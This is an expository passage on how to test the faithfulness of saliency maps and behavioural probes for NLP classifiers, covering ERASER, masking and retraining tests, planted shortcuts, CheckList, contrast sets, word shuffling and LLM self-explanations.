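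The critics' main conclusion, that a map of raw weights does not establish which words produced a label, has held up. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that their results should caution anyone who wants a single faithful explanation from attention. They still maintain that learned weights contain information about which tokens matter, and that the usefulness of the weights depends on the network, the task and the kind of explanation a user wants. The survey *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) describes an early attempt by Shikhar Vashishth and colleagues to explain both sets of findings by comparing tasks. They argued in 2019 that attention is informative when a model has to relate two texts, such as a question and a passage. They found that when a model classifies a single text, the attention layer acts more like a gate, and its weights do little to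 explain the label.

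## How can saliency scores be tested, and how do they fare on LSTMs and transformers?

Researchers can check a saliency map of a linear bag-of-words classifier against each word's true contribution. They don't have these true values for LSTMs and transformers, so they have to test those maps indirectly, and in the past many didn't test them at all. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (2020) reviewed 50 works and found that 32 had no standard evaluation of their explanations, or only an informal one.

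### Removing the highlighted words

The most common test removes the words that a map highlights and checks how the output changes. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, set out two versions of it. Let $m(x)$ be the probability of the predicted label for text $x$, $r$ the highlighted words and $x\setminus r$ the rest of the text. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)-m(x\setminus r),\qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)-m(r)$$

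Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the words that produced the prediction should lower its probability. Sufficiency should be low, because those words alone should be enough to support the prediction. The table uses invented numbers to show both measures for the review "a great film with superb acting", which has a predicted probability of 0.95 of being favourable.

| Highlighted | Probability without these words | Probability with only these words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
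|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| great, superb | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.43 | −0.01 |
| film | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.45 |

Highlighting "great" alone is sufficient but not comprehensive, because the classifier can still rely on "superb" when "great" is removed. Highlighting more words usually improves both sufficiency and comprehensiveness, so a fair comparison must use the same number of words for each method. DeYoung and colleagues average the results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

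ERASER is a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the words or sentences that support each label. These marks allow a separate test of plausibility. The average text length ranges from 16 tokens for sentence pairs to 4,761 for clinical trial reports. The next table gives results for a BERT model with an LSTM and an attention layer on top. In the e-SNLI dataset, the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The match with human marks is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking.

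| Ranking | Film reviews: compr. | suff. | human match | e-SNLI: compr. | suff. | human match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 | 0.105 | 0.583 | 0.395 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 | 0.180 | 0.472 | 0.416 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 | 0.437 | 0.389 | 0.513 |
| Random order | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 | 0.081 | 0.487 | 0.357 |

On film reviews, attention matched the human marks best of the three methods and LIME worst, but LIME did best on both removal measures. LIME has an advantage on these measures because it fits its scores to the classifier's outputs on texts with words removed. On e-SNLI, keeping only the words with the most attention preserved the prediction less well than keeping random words.

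### Inputs unlike the training data

The main objection to these measures is that removing words produces a text unlike any the classifier was trained on. The probability may then fall because the text is unusual rather than because the removed words mattered to the prediction.

A linear bag-of-words classifier doesn't have this problem, because a missing word has the value zero, which is the usual value of almost every feature. If single words are the only features, removing a word sets its feature to zero and subtracts its contribution from the logit. In the worked example for "we stand against all forms of injustice", the logit was −3.0, a 95% probability of cheating, and "injustice" contributed −3.6. Without the word, the logit is 0.6 and the probability of cheating is 35%, so the comprehensiveness of "injustice" is 0.60. With "injustice" alone, the logit is the intercept of 0.3 minus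 3.6, or −3.3, so sufficiency is about −0.01. Removing "against" would leave the ungrammatical "we stand all forms of injustice", but the bad grammar wouldn't affect the logit of a model that uses only single words.

Deleting "against" from BERT's input moves every later token to a new position and breaks the grammar, and BERT is sensitive to these changes. Replacing the word with the mask token keeps the positions, but ordinary fine-tuning examples contain no mask tokens.

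Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) sharpen the objection in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They accept that for one trained model the changed words must have caused any drop, since nothing else changed, but they question where the model's response to the altered text comes from. For example, a BERT model might be trained to label single words from a sentiment dictionary. The importance of "good" is then the output for "good" minus the output for a lone mask token. Training did not cover lone masks, so the output for the mask depends on the model's random initial values and other settings. If the outputs are 0.95 for "good" and 0.50 for the mask, "good" scores 0.45. Another training run might give 0.90 for the mask, and "good" would then score only 0.05. Hase and colleagues call a map that depends on such accidents "socially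 misaligned", because people expect a map to reflect what the model learned from data.

One study tested how badly five ways of removing tokens disturb BERT and RoBERTa, a version of BERT with improved pre-training, by removing the same random tokens each way and comparing the loss of accuracy. Using mask tokens and blocking all attention to the removed tokens both worked well. On SST-2, setting the word vectors to zero lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than using mask tokens did, and deleting tokens lowered RoBERTa's by up to 4.7 points more than blocking attention did. Averaging the output over plausible replacement words, a method meant to keep texts realistic, was often more than ten points worse than the best option.

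Their remedy is to train the model on reduced texts too. For every training text, they add a copy with the same label that keeps a random 5% to 50% of the tokens. This lowered accuracy on normal texts by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but it improved accuracy on reduced texts by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between ways of removing a word.

Training on reduced texts also changed which explanations looked good. On SNLI, the dataset on which e-SNLI is based, Anchors had a sufficiency score of 11.9 points for ordinary BERT models and LIME had 20.0. Lower is better, so Anchors seemed better. For models trained on reduced texts, LIME did better, with 27.1 against 31.0 for Anchors. Hase and colleagues also drew random sets of words and kept the set with the best score. This reached −1.5 on ordinary models, far better than LIME, but only 15.4 after the extra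 training. They attribute this to unfamiliar inputs, which make it easier to find a set of words that pushes the model's confidence to an extreme. A good sufficiency score on an ordinary BERT classifier may therefore partly reflect the model's erratic behaviour on fragments of text.

### Retraining and masked training

Another way to avoid unfamiliar inputs is to mask the highlighted words throughout the dataset and train a new classifier on the result. If the words were important, the new classifier should do worse than one trained on texts with random words masked. Sara Hooker and colleagues introduced this test for images in 2019 and called it ROAR (remove and retrain).

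Redundancy weakens it. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", masking "great" leaves enough to identify the sentiment, so a correct map could fail. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, therefore mask a tenth of the tokens, retrain, compute new saliency scores and mask another tenth, until nothing is left. Once "great" has gone, a faithful method should highlight "liked". If $p(r)$ is the performance with a share $r$ of the tokens masked by the method, and $b(r)$ the performance with the same share masked at random, the score is

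$$\frac{\int_0^1 \big(b(r)-p(r)\big)\,dr}{\int_0^1 \big(b(r)-b(1)\big)\,dr}$$

A method scores 0% if it does no better than chance and 100% if it immediately reduces performance to the level of fully masked text. The table gives these scores for LSTMs with attention and for RoBERTa. The last dataset, bAbI-3, contains artificial stories with questions about them.

| Dataset | LSTM: attention | gradient | gradient × input | integrated gradients | RoBERTa: gradient | gradient × input | integrated gradients |
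|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 18.6 | 32.9 |
| IMDB | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 16.9 | 35.1 |
| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 |
| Diabetes notes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 53.4 | 26.1 |
| bAbI-3 | 77.7 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 | 34.0 | 22.4 | −27.9 |

No method was best for every model and dataset. On SNLI, integrated gradients was the best method for RoBERTa but worse than chance for the LSTM. It also takes about 50 times as much computation as the plain gradient, which did better on the hospital notes and the stories. Attention did well on most datasets, even though these were the LSTMs and data that Jain and Wallace had used to argue against it.

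Because every step trains a new classifier, these results describe a kind of classifier on a dataset rather than any particular trained model. A map could pass by marking words that are informative about the label even if the original classifier ignored them. The masking can also leak the label. If a method masks "bad" only in negative reviews, the new classifier can learn that any remaining "bad" is a sign of a positive review. Madsen, Meade and colleagues argue that such leaks can make a method look worse than it is but never better.

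Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, prepare the classifier in advance so that they can test it directly, much as Hase and colleagues do. During fine-tuning, they leave half of each batch intact and mask a random share of the tokens in the other half, anywhere from none to all. On 16 datasets, RoBERTa lost no accuracy on normal text, though training took up to about twice as many passes through the data and sometimes failed on the artificial stories. When every token was masked, ordinary RoBERTa classifiers did worse than always guessing the most common label, a clear sign that they could not handle such input properly. The specially trained classifiers matched that baseline.

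Training a model on randomly masked texts doesn't guarantee that texts masked according to a saliency map will resemble its training data. A statistical test therefore compared the model's internal activations on these texts with its activations on randomly masked validation texts. Only the models trained with random masking consistently showed no significant difference, except on a few datasets at 100% masking.

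On SST-2, occlusion scored 171% on the measure above, integrated gradients 106%, the gradient 40% and gradient times input −12%. Scores can exceed 100% because a signed method can mask only the words that favour the correct label, pushing the classifier towards the wrong one. When the researchers ignored signs, occlusion scored 55%, integrated gradients 45%, the gradient 40% and gradient times input 24%. Much of occlusion's lead therefore came from distinguishing words that favoured the label from words that counted against it. Occlusion also computes its scores by masking tokens, as the test does. A search that directly optimised the masking order for the test score reached 187%.

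### Planted shortcuts

Removal tests never reveal the correct map. Bastings and colleagues create one by planting a shortcut, so that they know which tokens decide the label. They invent tokens that occur nowhere in the data, here called A, B and C, and use three kinds of rule:

- **Single token:** A means label 0 and B means label 1.
- **Token in context:** A and B have these meanings only if C is also in the text.
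- **Ordered pair:** A before B means label 0, and B before A means label 1.

The two-token rules imitate a real problem in which BERT models trained on IMDB learn to rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10", where "3" means little without its neighbours. To plant a rule, Bastings and colleagues copy random texts, enlarging the dataset by 20%, then insert the tokens at random positions in the copies and set the labels by the rule. For the two-token rules, they also insert one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that neither token alone predicts it.

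They then check that the classifier uses the shortcut. On test texts whose labels follow the rule, the LSTMs averaged 99.95% accuracy and the BERT models 99.91%, and none scored below 99.7%. Models trained on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, so nothing else in them predicts the label. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points on average. A faithful method should therefore rank the planted tokens first.

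Each cell in the table gives the percentage of correct tokens in the top place (single token) or the top two places (token in context and ordered pair). Integrated gradients uses logits, with the unknown-word token as the baseline for the LSTM and the mask token for BERT. LIME uses 3,000 altered texts with the unknown-word token. The gradient row uses the L2 norm.

| Classifier | Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Toxic comments |
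|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | gradient | 95 / 50 / 51 | 100 / 50 / 52 | 37 / 54 / 56 |
| LSTM | gradient × input | 100 / 76 / 92 | 100 / 35 / 81 | 100 / 68 / 88 |
| LSTM | integrated gradients | 100 / 88 / 71 | 100 / 71 / 81 | 100 / 71 / 78 |
| LSTM | LIME | 100 / 84 / 85 | 100 / 66 / 80 | 100 / 85 / 66 |
| BERT | gradient | 99 / 99 / 100 | 99 / 87 / 96 | 99 / 99 / 100 |
| BERT | gradient × input | 29 / 58 / 31 | 59 / 35 / 50 | 41 / 43 / 47 |
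| BERT | integrated gradients | 71 / 58 / 71 | 99 / 64 / 61 | 70 / 50 / 47 |
| BERT | LIME | 98 / 88 / 77 | 99 / 77 / 71 | 100 / 59 / 78 |

The simplest method is nearly perfect on BERT but finds about half of the two-token shortcuts on the LSTM. Gradient times input shows roughly the opposite pattern. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy, but do not test this.

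Success at finding a one-token shortcut did not carry over to shortcuts made of two tokens. On IMDB, gradient times input always found the LSTM's single token but only 35% of the tokens in context. A second measure is how far down the ranking a developer must read to find the whole shortcut. Gradient times input averaged 212 places, compared with 161 for a random order. LIME on BERT found 77% of the tokens in context on IMDB but averaged 97 places, because it usually ranked the tokens it missed very low. The gradient on BERT averaged about two places, the best possible result.

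Each result comes from a single trained model, so small differences mean little. A planted token that determines the label is also easier to identify than the mixed evidence in an ordinary review. This may be why the gradient was so reliable here but did worse than integrated gradients in the masking tests of RoBERTa on SST-2. The L2 norm has no sign, but this hardly matters when one or two tokens determine the label.

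### Randomised models

Randomisation tests change the model but not the text. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) applies two such tests to BERT, RoBERTa and smaller versions of both, using financial headlines, film reviews and short biographies. One compares two classifiers that differ only in the random initial values of the layers above the pre-trained encoder. The other compares a trained classifier with a copy that has those layers reset to random values. For each text, the paper takes the top quarter of tokens from each classifier's saliency map, then divides the number of tokens in both selections by the number in either. Two random selections would overlap by about 14%.

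| Method | Two trained classifiers | Trained and randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% |

The two trained classifiers chose the same label for nearly all texts. The comparison uses only those texts, yet the classifiers' saliency maps still differed considerably. For the three gradient methods, randomising the top layers changed the maps about as much as retraining did. Only KernelSHAP clearly distinguished a trained classifier from a randomised one.

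Both results are compatible with correct maps. When a review contains several words of praise, two classifiers can reach the same label through different words, and their maps should then differ. The paper mentions this redundancy as a possible cause. The randomised copy, unlike the separately trained second classifier, kept the trained classifier's entire encoder, so the similar gradients in that pair may just reflect the shared layers. An unchanged map is still misleading if a developer reads it as a record of what the whole classifier learned.

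Another test in the paper removed tokens from the top of each ranking until the label changed. Even on the randomised copies, every method needed fewer removals than a random order, and KernelSHAP needed about half as many on SST-2 with BERT. A classifier with random top layers still responds to some words more than others, and a faithful method should find them. Beating a random order therefore does not show that the highlighted words reflect anything learned from the labels. The paper recommends reporting the score on an untrained model as a baseline.

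### Disagreement between methods

If methods are faithful, one might expect them to agree. *Order in the Court* compares LIME, integrated gradients, two versions of SHAP and DeepLIFT, which scores tokens by comparing each neuron's activation with its value on a reference input. The average Kendall correlation between their rankings was 0.43 on a bidirectional LSTM and 0.11 on DistilBERT, excluding each SHAP version's comparison with the method it is based on. On SST-2, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT agreed closely on the LSTM (0.87) but hardly at all on DistilBERT (0.05). Attention agreed poorly with the other methods on both the LSTM (0.18) and DistilBERT (0.17).

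*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), an extended version of the study, reports similar results with Pearson and Spearman correlations. The low values therefore can't be explained only by the fact that Kendall correlation treats important and unimportant tokens equally, a problem that had affected the early attention experiments.

Part of the gap between the two classifiers may come from the choice of baseline. Neely and colleagues used the padding token wherever a method needed a baseline. In the experiments with planted tokens, integrated gradients with that baseline found a single planted token at least 99% of the time on LSTMs, but only 28% to 79% of the time on BERT. A poor baseline would lower the agreement on DistilBERT even if transformers were no harder to explain.

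Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using agreement between methods to judge explanations. Methods measure different things, so several rankings can be faithful to the same prediction, and there is no reason to make one of them the standard for the rest. *Order in the Court* instead recommends diagnostic tests such as those of Atanasova and colleagues. The 2022 version advises trying several methods and asking people whether the results fit their intuition for the task. Asking people measures plausibility, so it can't replace a test of faithfulness.

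### Preferences for positions and words

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, look for biases that a saliency method has regardless of the task. They fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT, a 2024 redesign of BERT, on artificial texts with random labels. Each text had 20 tokens, such as a random series of full stops and commas. The classifiers had nothing to learn and performed at chance level, so an unbiased method's highest-scoring token should fall in each position equally often across a thousand test texts.

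It did not. The table gives the distance between the actual distribution of positions and an even one, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), for ten training runs combined.

| Texts | BERT: gradient | BERT: LIME | ModernBERT: gradient | ModernBERT: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table", "the" and full stops | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Full stops and commas | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| Different punctuation marks | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

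For ModernBERT on the full stops and commas, the gradient strongly favoured the first token of each text. Integrated gradients spread its top scores more evenly across positions but favoured full stops over commas. Averaged over six methods, ModernBERT showed less position bias than BERT on two of the three sets of texts and tied on the third, but it had more word bias on all three.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did not reveal the problem. On the punctuation texts, both were close to zero for every method, including the gradient, because removing tokens never changed the output much. Kamp and colleagues suggest treating such near-zero values as a sign that the classifier has learned nothing worth explaining.

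The position bias could come from the method or from the classifier. A classifier trained on random labels may still respond slightly more to its first token, and a faithful map would show this. Kamp and colleagues found that methods differed on the same classifier, and they take this as evidence that at least some methods add their own bias. They also found that the method with the most position bias was always the least like the others. This is partly arithmetic, since a method far from an even distribution is also far from methods close to that distribution.

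They repeated the test on a learnable task. Each text combined three sentences that all stated a cause, or three that did not, and appeared in all six possible orders. The classifiers had F1 scores above 0.98. Without position bias, the top token would fall in each of the three positions a third of the time. In texts without causes, BERT's maps leaned towards the last sentence more than in texts with causes, while ModernBERT's showed almost no bias. In texts with causes, the distance for ModernBERT ranged from 0.01 with LIME to 0.11 with a version of SHAP. These biases are much smaller than most of those on random labels, so a strong real signal seems to reduce position bias.

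### What a method must pass before its map is evidence

Results vary with the classifier, the task and the settings, so a developer has to test a method on the classifier in question. For example, a developer might suspect that a BERT classifier for moral values labels tweets as fairness because they begin with "we stand". This shortcut is an ordered pair, so a single planted token would be too easy a test. The developer should instead plant an artificial ordered pair in the same tweets, confirm that a copy of the classifier has learned it, and keep only the methods that rank both tokens at the top. Judging by the results of Bastings and colleagues, the L2 norm of the gradient would probably pass this test on BERT and fail it on an LSTM.

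The method's ranking of tokens should also outperform a random order when the developer masks tokens in ordinary tweets. For BERT, this test requires a classifier trained on masked text, and the ranking should outperform the random order by a clearly larger margin than it does on a copy of the classifier with random top layers. Another copy, trained on shuffled labels, shows how often the method ranks the first two words highest when the labels are unrelated to the text. This check is needed because a method that favours the start of any text could highlight "we stand" even if the classifier ignored it. To attribute the pattern to the training data and not just to one trained classifier, the developer has to find it again after retraining from new initial values.

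A saliency map that passes is evidence that "we stand" affects this classifier's output. If the map was computed with the L2 norm, it does not show whether the words count for or against fairness, but the developer can find out by removing them and running the classifier again.

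## What do changes to the input reveal about how a classifier reaches its decisions?

A developer can find out how a word affects a classifier's output by changing the word and running the classifier again. A behavioural test consists of a planned change like this and a record of the output before and after it. It requires no access to the model's internals, so the same test works on a bag-of-words classifier, an LSTM and a transformer.

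Four short texts are enough to distinguish a classifier that adds up single words from one that combines them. If $f$ is the logit for a favourable review, the developer calculates

$$D = f(\text{not good}) - f(\text{not bad}) - f(\text{good}) + f(\text{bad})$$

The first two terms give the effect of changing "bad" to "good" after "not". The last two subtract the effect of the same change without "not". In a linear model on single words, both effects equal $w_{\text{good}}-w_{\text{bad}}$, so $D$ is zero. Suppose the logits are −1.5 for "not good", 0.5 for "not bad", 2 for "good" and −2 for "bad". Changing "bad" to "good" then lowers the logit by 2 after "not" and raises it by 4 when the word is alone, so $D=-2-4=-6$, which no set of separate word scores can produce.

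The test can give false positives. It has to use logits, because the sigmoid makes even a purely additive model's outputs non-additive. With scores of 2 for "good", −2 for "bad" and −1 for "not", $D$ is zero in logits but −0.08 in probabilities. The texts should also be equally long if the classifier averages over words, as fastText does. Averaging halves the effect of "good" in a two-word text, so $D$ is −2 even if the model treats every word separately. Comparing "not good" and "not bad" with "film good" and "film bad" makes $D$ zero again.

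An n-gram model can pass the test using only its weights for word pairs. Its $D$ is the weight of "not good" minus the weight of "not bad", which can easily be −6. But in "not at all good", only a four-word feature contains both "not" and "good". A model with n-grams of up to three words therefore gives a $D$ of exactly zero when the developer compares "not at all good" and "not at all bad" with "at all good" and "at all bad". LSTMs and transformers have no such fixed window, so their $D$ may shrink with distance without ever reaching zero.

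A nonzero $D$ does not prove that the classifier uses word order, because a network that receives only word counts can produce one by multiplying the count of "not" by the count of "good". That network gives "not good" and "good not" the same logit, so a test of word order has to rearrange the words.

### Checklists of expected behaviour

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduces CheckList, a system of such tests. Users list the abilities a classifier needs, such as handling negation or names, and write up to three types of test for each. A minimum functionality test uses simple texts with known labels. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the prediction, such as replacing one person's name with another. A directional test makes a change that should move the output in a particular direction, such as adding "You are lame" to a tweet. Templates like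 "I didn't love the {food, flight, service}" produce hundreds of cases at a time.

The table gives failure rates, in percent, for three commercial sentiment services in late 2019 and for two transformers fine-tuned on SST-2.

| Example | Correct label | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." | positive or neutral | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
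| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | positive or neutral | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | negative | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |
| "This aircraft is not private." | neutral | 40.4 | 39.6 | 74.2 | 98.4 | 95.4 |
| One person's name replaced by another | unchanged | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 |

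A classifier that only added up words would probably fail the second and third tests almost every time, because "awful" and "great" would outweigh everything else. BERT comes close to that failure rate on the second test, but RoBERTa does not. The two models have the same basic architecture, and their accuracies on SST-2 are only about two points apart (92.7% and 94.8%), so knowing their architecture and accuracy would not have been enough to predict this difference.

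The failures on "This aircraft is not private" have a different cause. SST-2 has no neutral label, so Ribeiro and colleagues counted a probability of positive sentiment between one third and two thirds as neutral. BERT also failed 94.6% of neutral sentences that contained no negation, so its failures on negated neutral sentences are not evidence that it mishandles negation.

### Edits that change the correct label

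Template sentences are simpler than most real reviews. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) instead asked experts to make small edits to existing test texts, usually so that the correct label changed. The experts made the edits without seeing any model's predictions, to avoid targeting one model's weaknesses. On IMDB film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the originals to 84.2% on the edited versions, while human accuracy fell from 94.3% to 93.9%.

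BERT labelled both versions correctly for 77.8% of the reviews. The three figures together suggest that it almost never got both versions wrong, so it got exactly one right for about a fifth of the reviews. In those cases BERT gave both versions the same label, since there are only two labels and the edit reverses the correct one.

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, compared all three kinds of classifier on a similar task. They paid crowd workers to rewrite IMDB reviews so that the opposite label applied, without making unnecessary changes. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of original reviews labelled correctly, then the percentage of rewritten ones. The SVM uses TF-IDF values.

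| Training reviews | SVM | Bidirectional LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0 / 51.0 | 79.3 / 55.7 | 87.4 / 82.2 |
| 1,700 rewritten | 58.3 / 91.2 | 62.5 / 89.1 | 80.4 / 90.8 |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1 / 54.3 | 80.4 / 59.6 | 90.2 / 86.1 |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7 / 87.3 | 81.5 / 92.0 | 88.5 / 95.1 |
| 19,000 originals | 87.8 / 60.9 | 86.3 / 68.0 | 93.2 / 88.3 |

The SVM trained on originals does no better than guessing on the rewritten reviews. In a linear model, an edit changes the logit only by the contributions of the edited words, and this SVM had also learned large weights for words that the workers had no reason to change. "Horror", "script" and "minutes" pushed its prediction towards negative, while "romantic", "life" and "both" pushed it towards positive. If enough of those words remain, changing a few phrases is not enough to reverse the prediction.

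The LSTM did little better than the SVM, even though it could use word order. BERT's advantage probably comes largely from pre-training. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that the misleading patterns may not have held in the much larger body of text that BERT was pre-trained on. An LSTM that received word vectors from ELMo, another pre-trained network, scored 66.7% on rewritten reviews, which was also better than the ordinary LSTM.

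These edits reveal more about irrelevant cues than about the use of context. After training on both versions, the SVM classified 87.3% of rewritten reviews correctly, so adding up words is enough for most of them. The workers often just replaced words like "bad" and "worst" with "great" and "best". Some of the improvement could come from the workers' style, since BERT distinguished rewritten reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy. But style cannot explain the results on Yelp reviews, which the workers did not edit. On those reviews, the SVM scored 87.6% after training on both versions and 81.8% after training on the same number of originals. The LSTM scored 86.2% and 78.0%, and BERT 89.4% and 85.3%.

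### Cutting a text down

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) tried to remove as many words as possible from an input without changing the predicted label. Their method, input reduction, removes the word with the lowest gradient-times-input score, recomputes the scores and repeats this as long as the prediction stays the same. A search over several candidates at each step finds even shorter texts.

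One network used LSTMs to label the sentence pairs in SNLI. The second sentence of each pair was cut to an average of 1.5 words. In one pair, the first sentence described a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street, and the second was "Two man is dancing on the street". The network predicted a contradiction with a confidence of 0.98. When only "dancing" was left of the second sentence, it still predicted a contradiction, with a confidence of 0.71, even though the couple in the first sentence were dancing.

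People often could not reach the network's answer from the shortened sentence. When the second sentence followed from the first, crowd workers recognised this 76.4% of the time with the full sentence and 27.7% with the shortened one. For contradictions the drop was smaller, from 76.2% to 60.6%, so some of the remaining words were still informative.

A one-word text that preserves the prediction can have two causes. Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, since the network was never trained to give low confidence on fragments. When they fine-tuned it to be uncertain about shortened texts, its accuracy stayed at 85.7% and the average length of those texts rose from 1.5 to 2.2 words. The other cause is a real shortcut in the data. In this dataset, "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" hardly ever occur in second sentences that follow from the first, and Kaushik and colleagues' LSTM reached 69.0% accuracy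 from the second sentence alone. The shortened texts also produced the same prediction 81.3% of the time in a network with a different design, which is easier to explain by cues in the shared training data than by quirks of one network.

Input reduction shows that the last remaining word is enough to produce the label on its own, but the network may still have used the other words in the full sentence. The main experiments included no transformers. For sentiment classification, Feng and colleagues report only that the results were similar.

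### Shuffling the words

A classifier that uses only single words gives every rearrangement of a text the same label. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) tested how close transformers come to this by randomly shuffling the words in sentences that BERT, RoBERTa and a related model had labelled correctly, with equal numbers for each of two labels. On SST-2, 84.0% of the predictions stayed correct. On four tasks with pairs of texts, where they shuffled one sentence of each pair, 75.7% to 89.4% stayed correct. But when the task was to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, accuracy fell to 50.7%, no better than chance. The models can therefore detect word order, but most of these tasks seldom required it.

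Pham and colleagues estimate that a single word can predict at least 60% of the labels in SST-2. They took the sentences that kept their label through five shuffles, about 65% of the data, and used LIME to find the most important word in each. The sentence was always positive when a sentiment dictionary listed that word as positive, and was negative 94.4% of the time when the dictionary listed it as negative. The dictionary contained only 57% of these words, so the estimate assumes that the rest are equally predictive.

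The task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another allows a direct comparison of LSTMs and transformers. In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) made 100 shuffled copies of each sentence pair, with every word in a new position. The last column counts only copies of pairs that the model labelled correctly in the original word order.

| Classifier | Kind | Accuracy in normal order | Shuffled copies with the correct label |
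|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | transformer | 90.6 | 70.7 |
| BART-large | transformer | 90.2 | 68.9 |
| DistilBERT | transformer | 80.0 | 77.5 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | LSTM | 66.2 | 80.0 |
| InferSent | recurrent | 65.8 | 84.2 |

A bag-of-words classifier would score 100 in the last column, and random guessing among the three labels about 33. All five networks are closer to word counting than their design would suggest, the recurrent networks more so than the two large transformers. Sinha and colleagues also found that RoBERTa correctly labelled at least one shuffled copy of 98.7% of the pairs, though a model that guessed at random would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 attempts. Training RoBERTa to be uncertain about shuffled text made it more sensitive to word order, lowering the 98.7% figure to about 33% with no loss of accuracy on text in normal order.

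Word order may matter little even in pre-training. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, pre-trained RoBERTa on sentences with shuffled words and then fine-tuned it on normal text. Its accuracy on SST-2 was 90.4%, compared with 93.8% after normal pre-training and 83.2% for a version without position embeddings. On PAWS, which asks whether two sentences made of nearly the same words have the same meaning, the corresponding accuracies were 89.7%, 94.5% and 57.2%. They conclude that pre-training helps mainly by teaching the model which words occur together.

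Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) point out in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* that this shuffling left some order intact. It moved whole words before the program split them into pieces, so the pieces of each word stayed in sequence. Neighbouring words in short sentences also often stayed together by chance. A linear probe trained on 10,000 word pairs correctly identified which of two words came first in a normal sentence 71.8% of the time from the shuffled model's representations, compared with 80.4% for the normal model and 50.2% (chance) for the model without position embeddings. Shuffled pre-training also lowered scores more on harder tasks, by an average of 8.1 points on those that depend on context, such as working out who "he" is in "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him".

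A classifier that gives the same answer after its input is shuffled may still use word order, because it can often infer the likely order from the words. "Thrilling are the performances" has only one sensible reading, which a model could recover before deciding. Sinha, Jia and colleagues reply that this recovers only the most probable order, which may not be the actual one. In "we stand against injustice, for equality", swapping "against" and "for" reverses the meaning while keeping the same words, so a pair like this tests the use of order better than a random shuffle does.

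Recent language models show a similar tolerance for shuffled words. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) gave models their step-by-step reasoning on competition mathematics problems with the words shuffled. The models still extracted the right answer 62% to 90% of the time, compared with less than 3% when random words replaced the original ones.

### Language models that explain their own labels

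A language model prompted for a label can also be prompted to explain it. It may output the most important word, or an edit that would change the label, called a self-generated counterfactual. For example, after labelling "we stand against all forms of injustice" as fairness, it might output that replacing "against" with "for" would have made the label cheating. This is a prediction about the model's own behaviour, so a user can check it by submitting the edited sentence. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) stresses that the check needs a new session, because the earlier answer could otherwise influence the later one.

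The paper found such explanations unreliable. When the models were free to edit as they liked, the label usually changed, but the edits were much larger than necessary. Rewriting a whole negative review as a positive one will change almost any classifier's label, so it reveals little about what the original label depended on. When asked for the smallest sufficient edit, the models tended to change too little to alter the label. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), which also covers two-label tasks, cautions that measures of faithfulness and edit size may not capture whether an explanation is useful to people.

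*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a less demanding test and reaches a more favourable conclusion. An observer sees a model's answer to one question and predicts its answer to a similar one, with or without the model's explanation. The explanations improved the predictions, which is good evidence that they contain information about how the model behaves. But an explanation can correctly describe a pattern in the answers without describing the computation that produces them.

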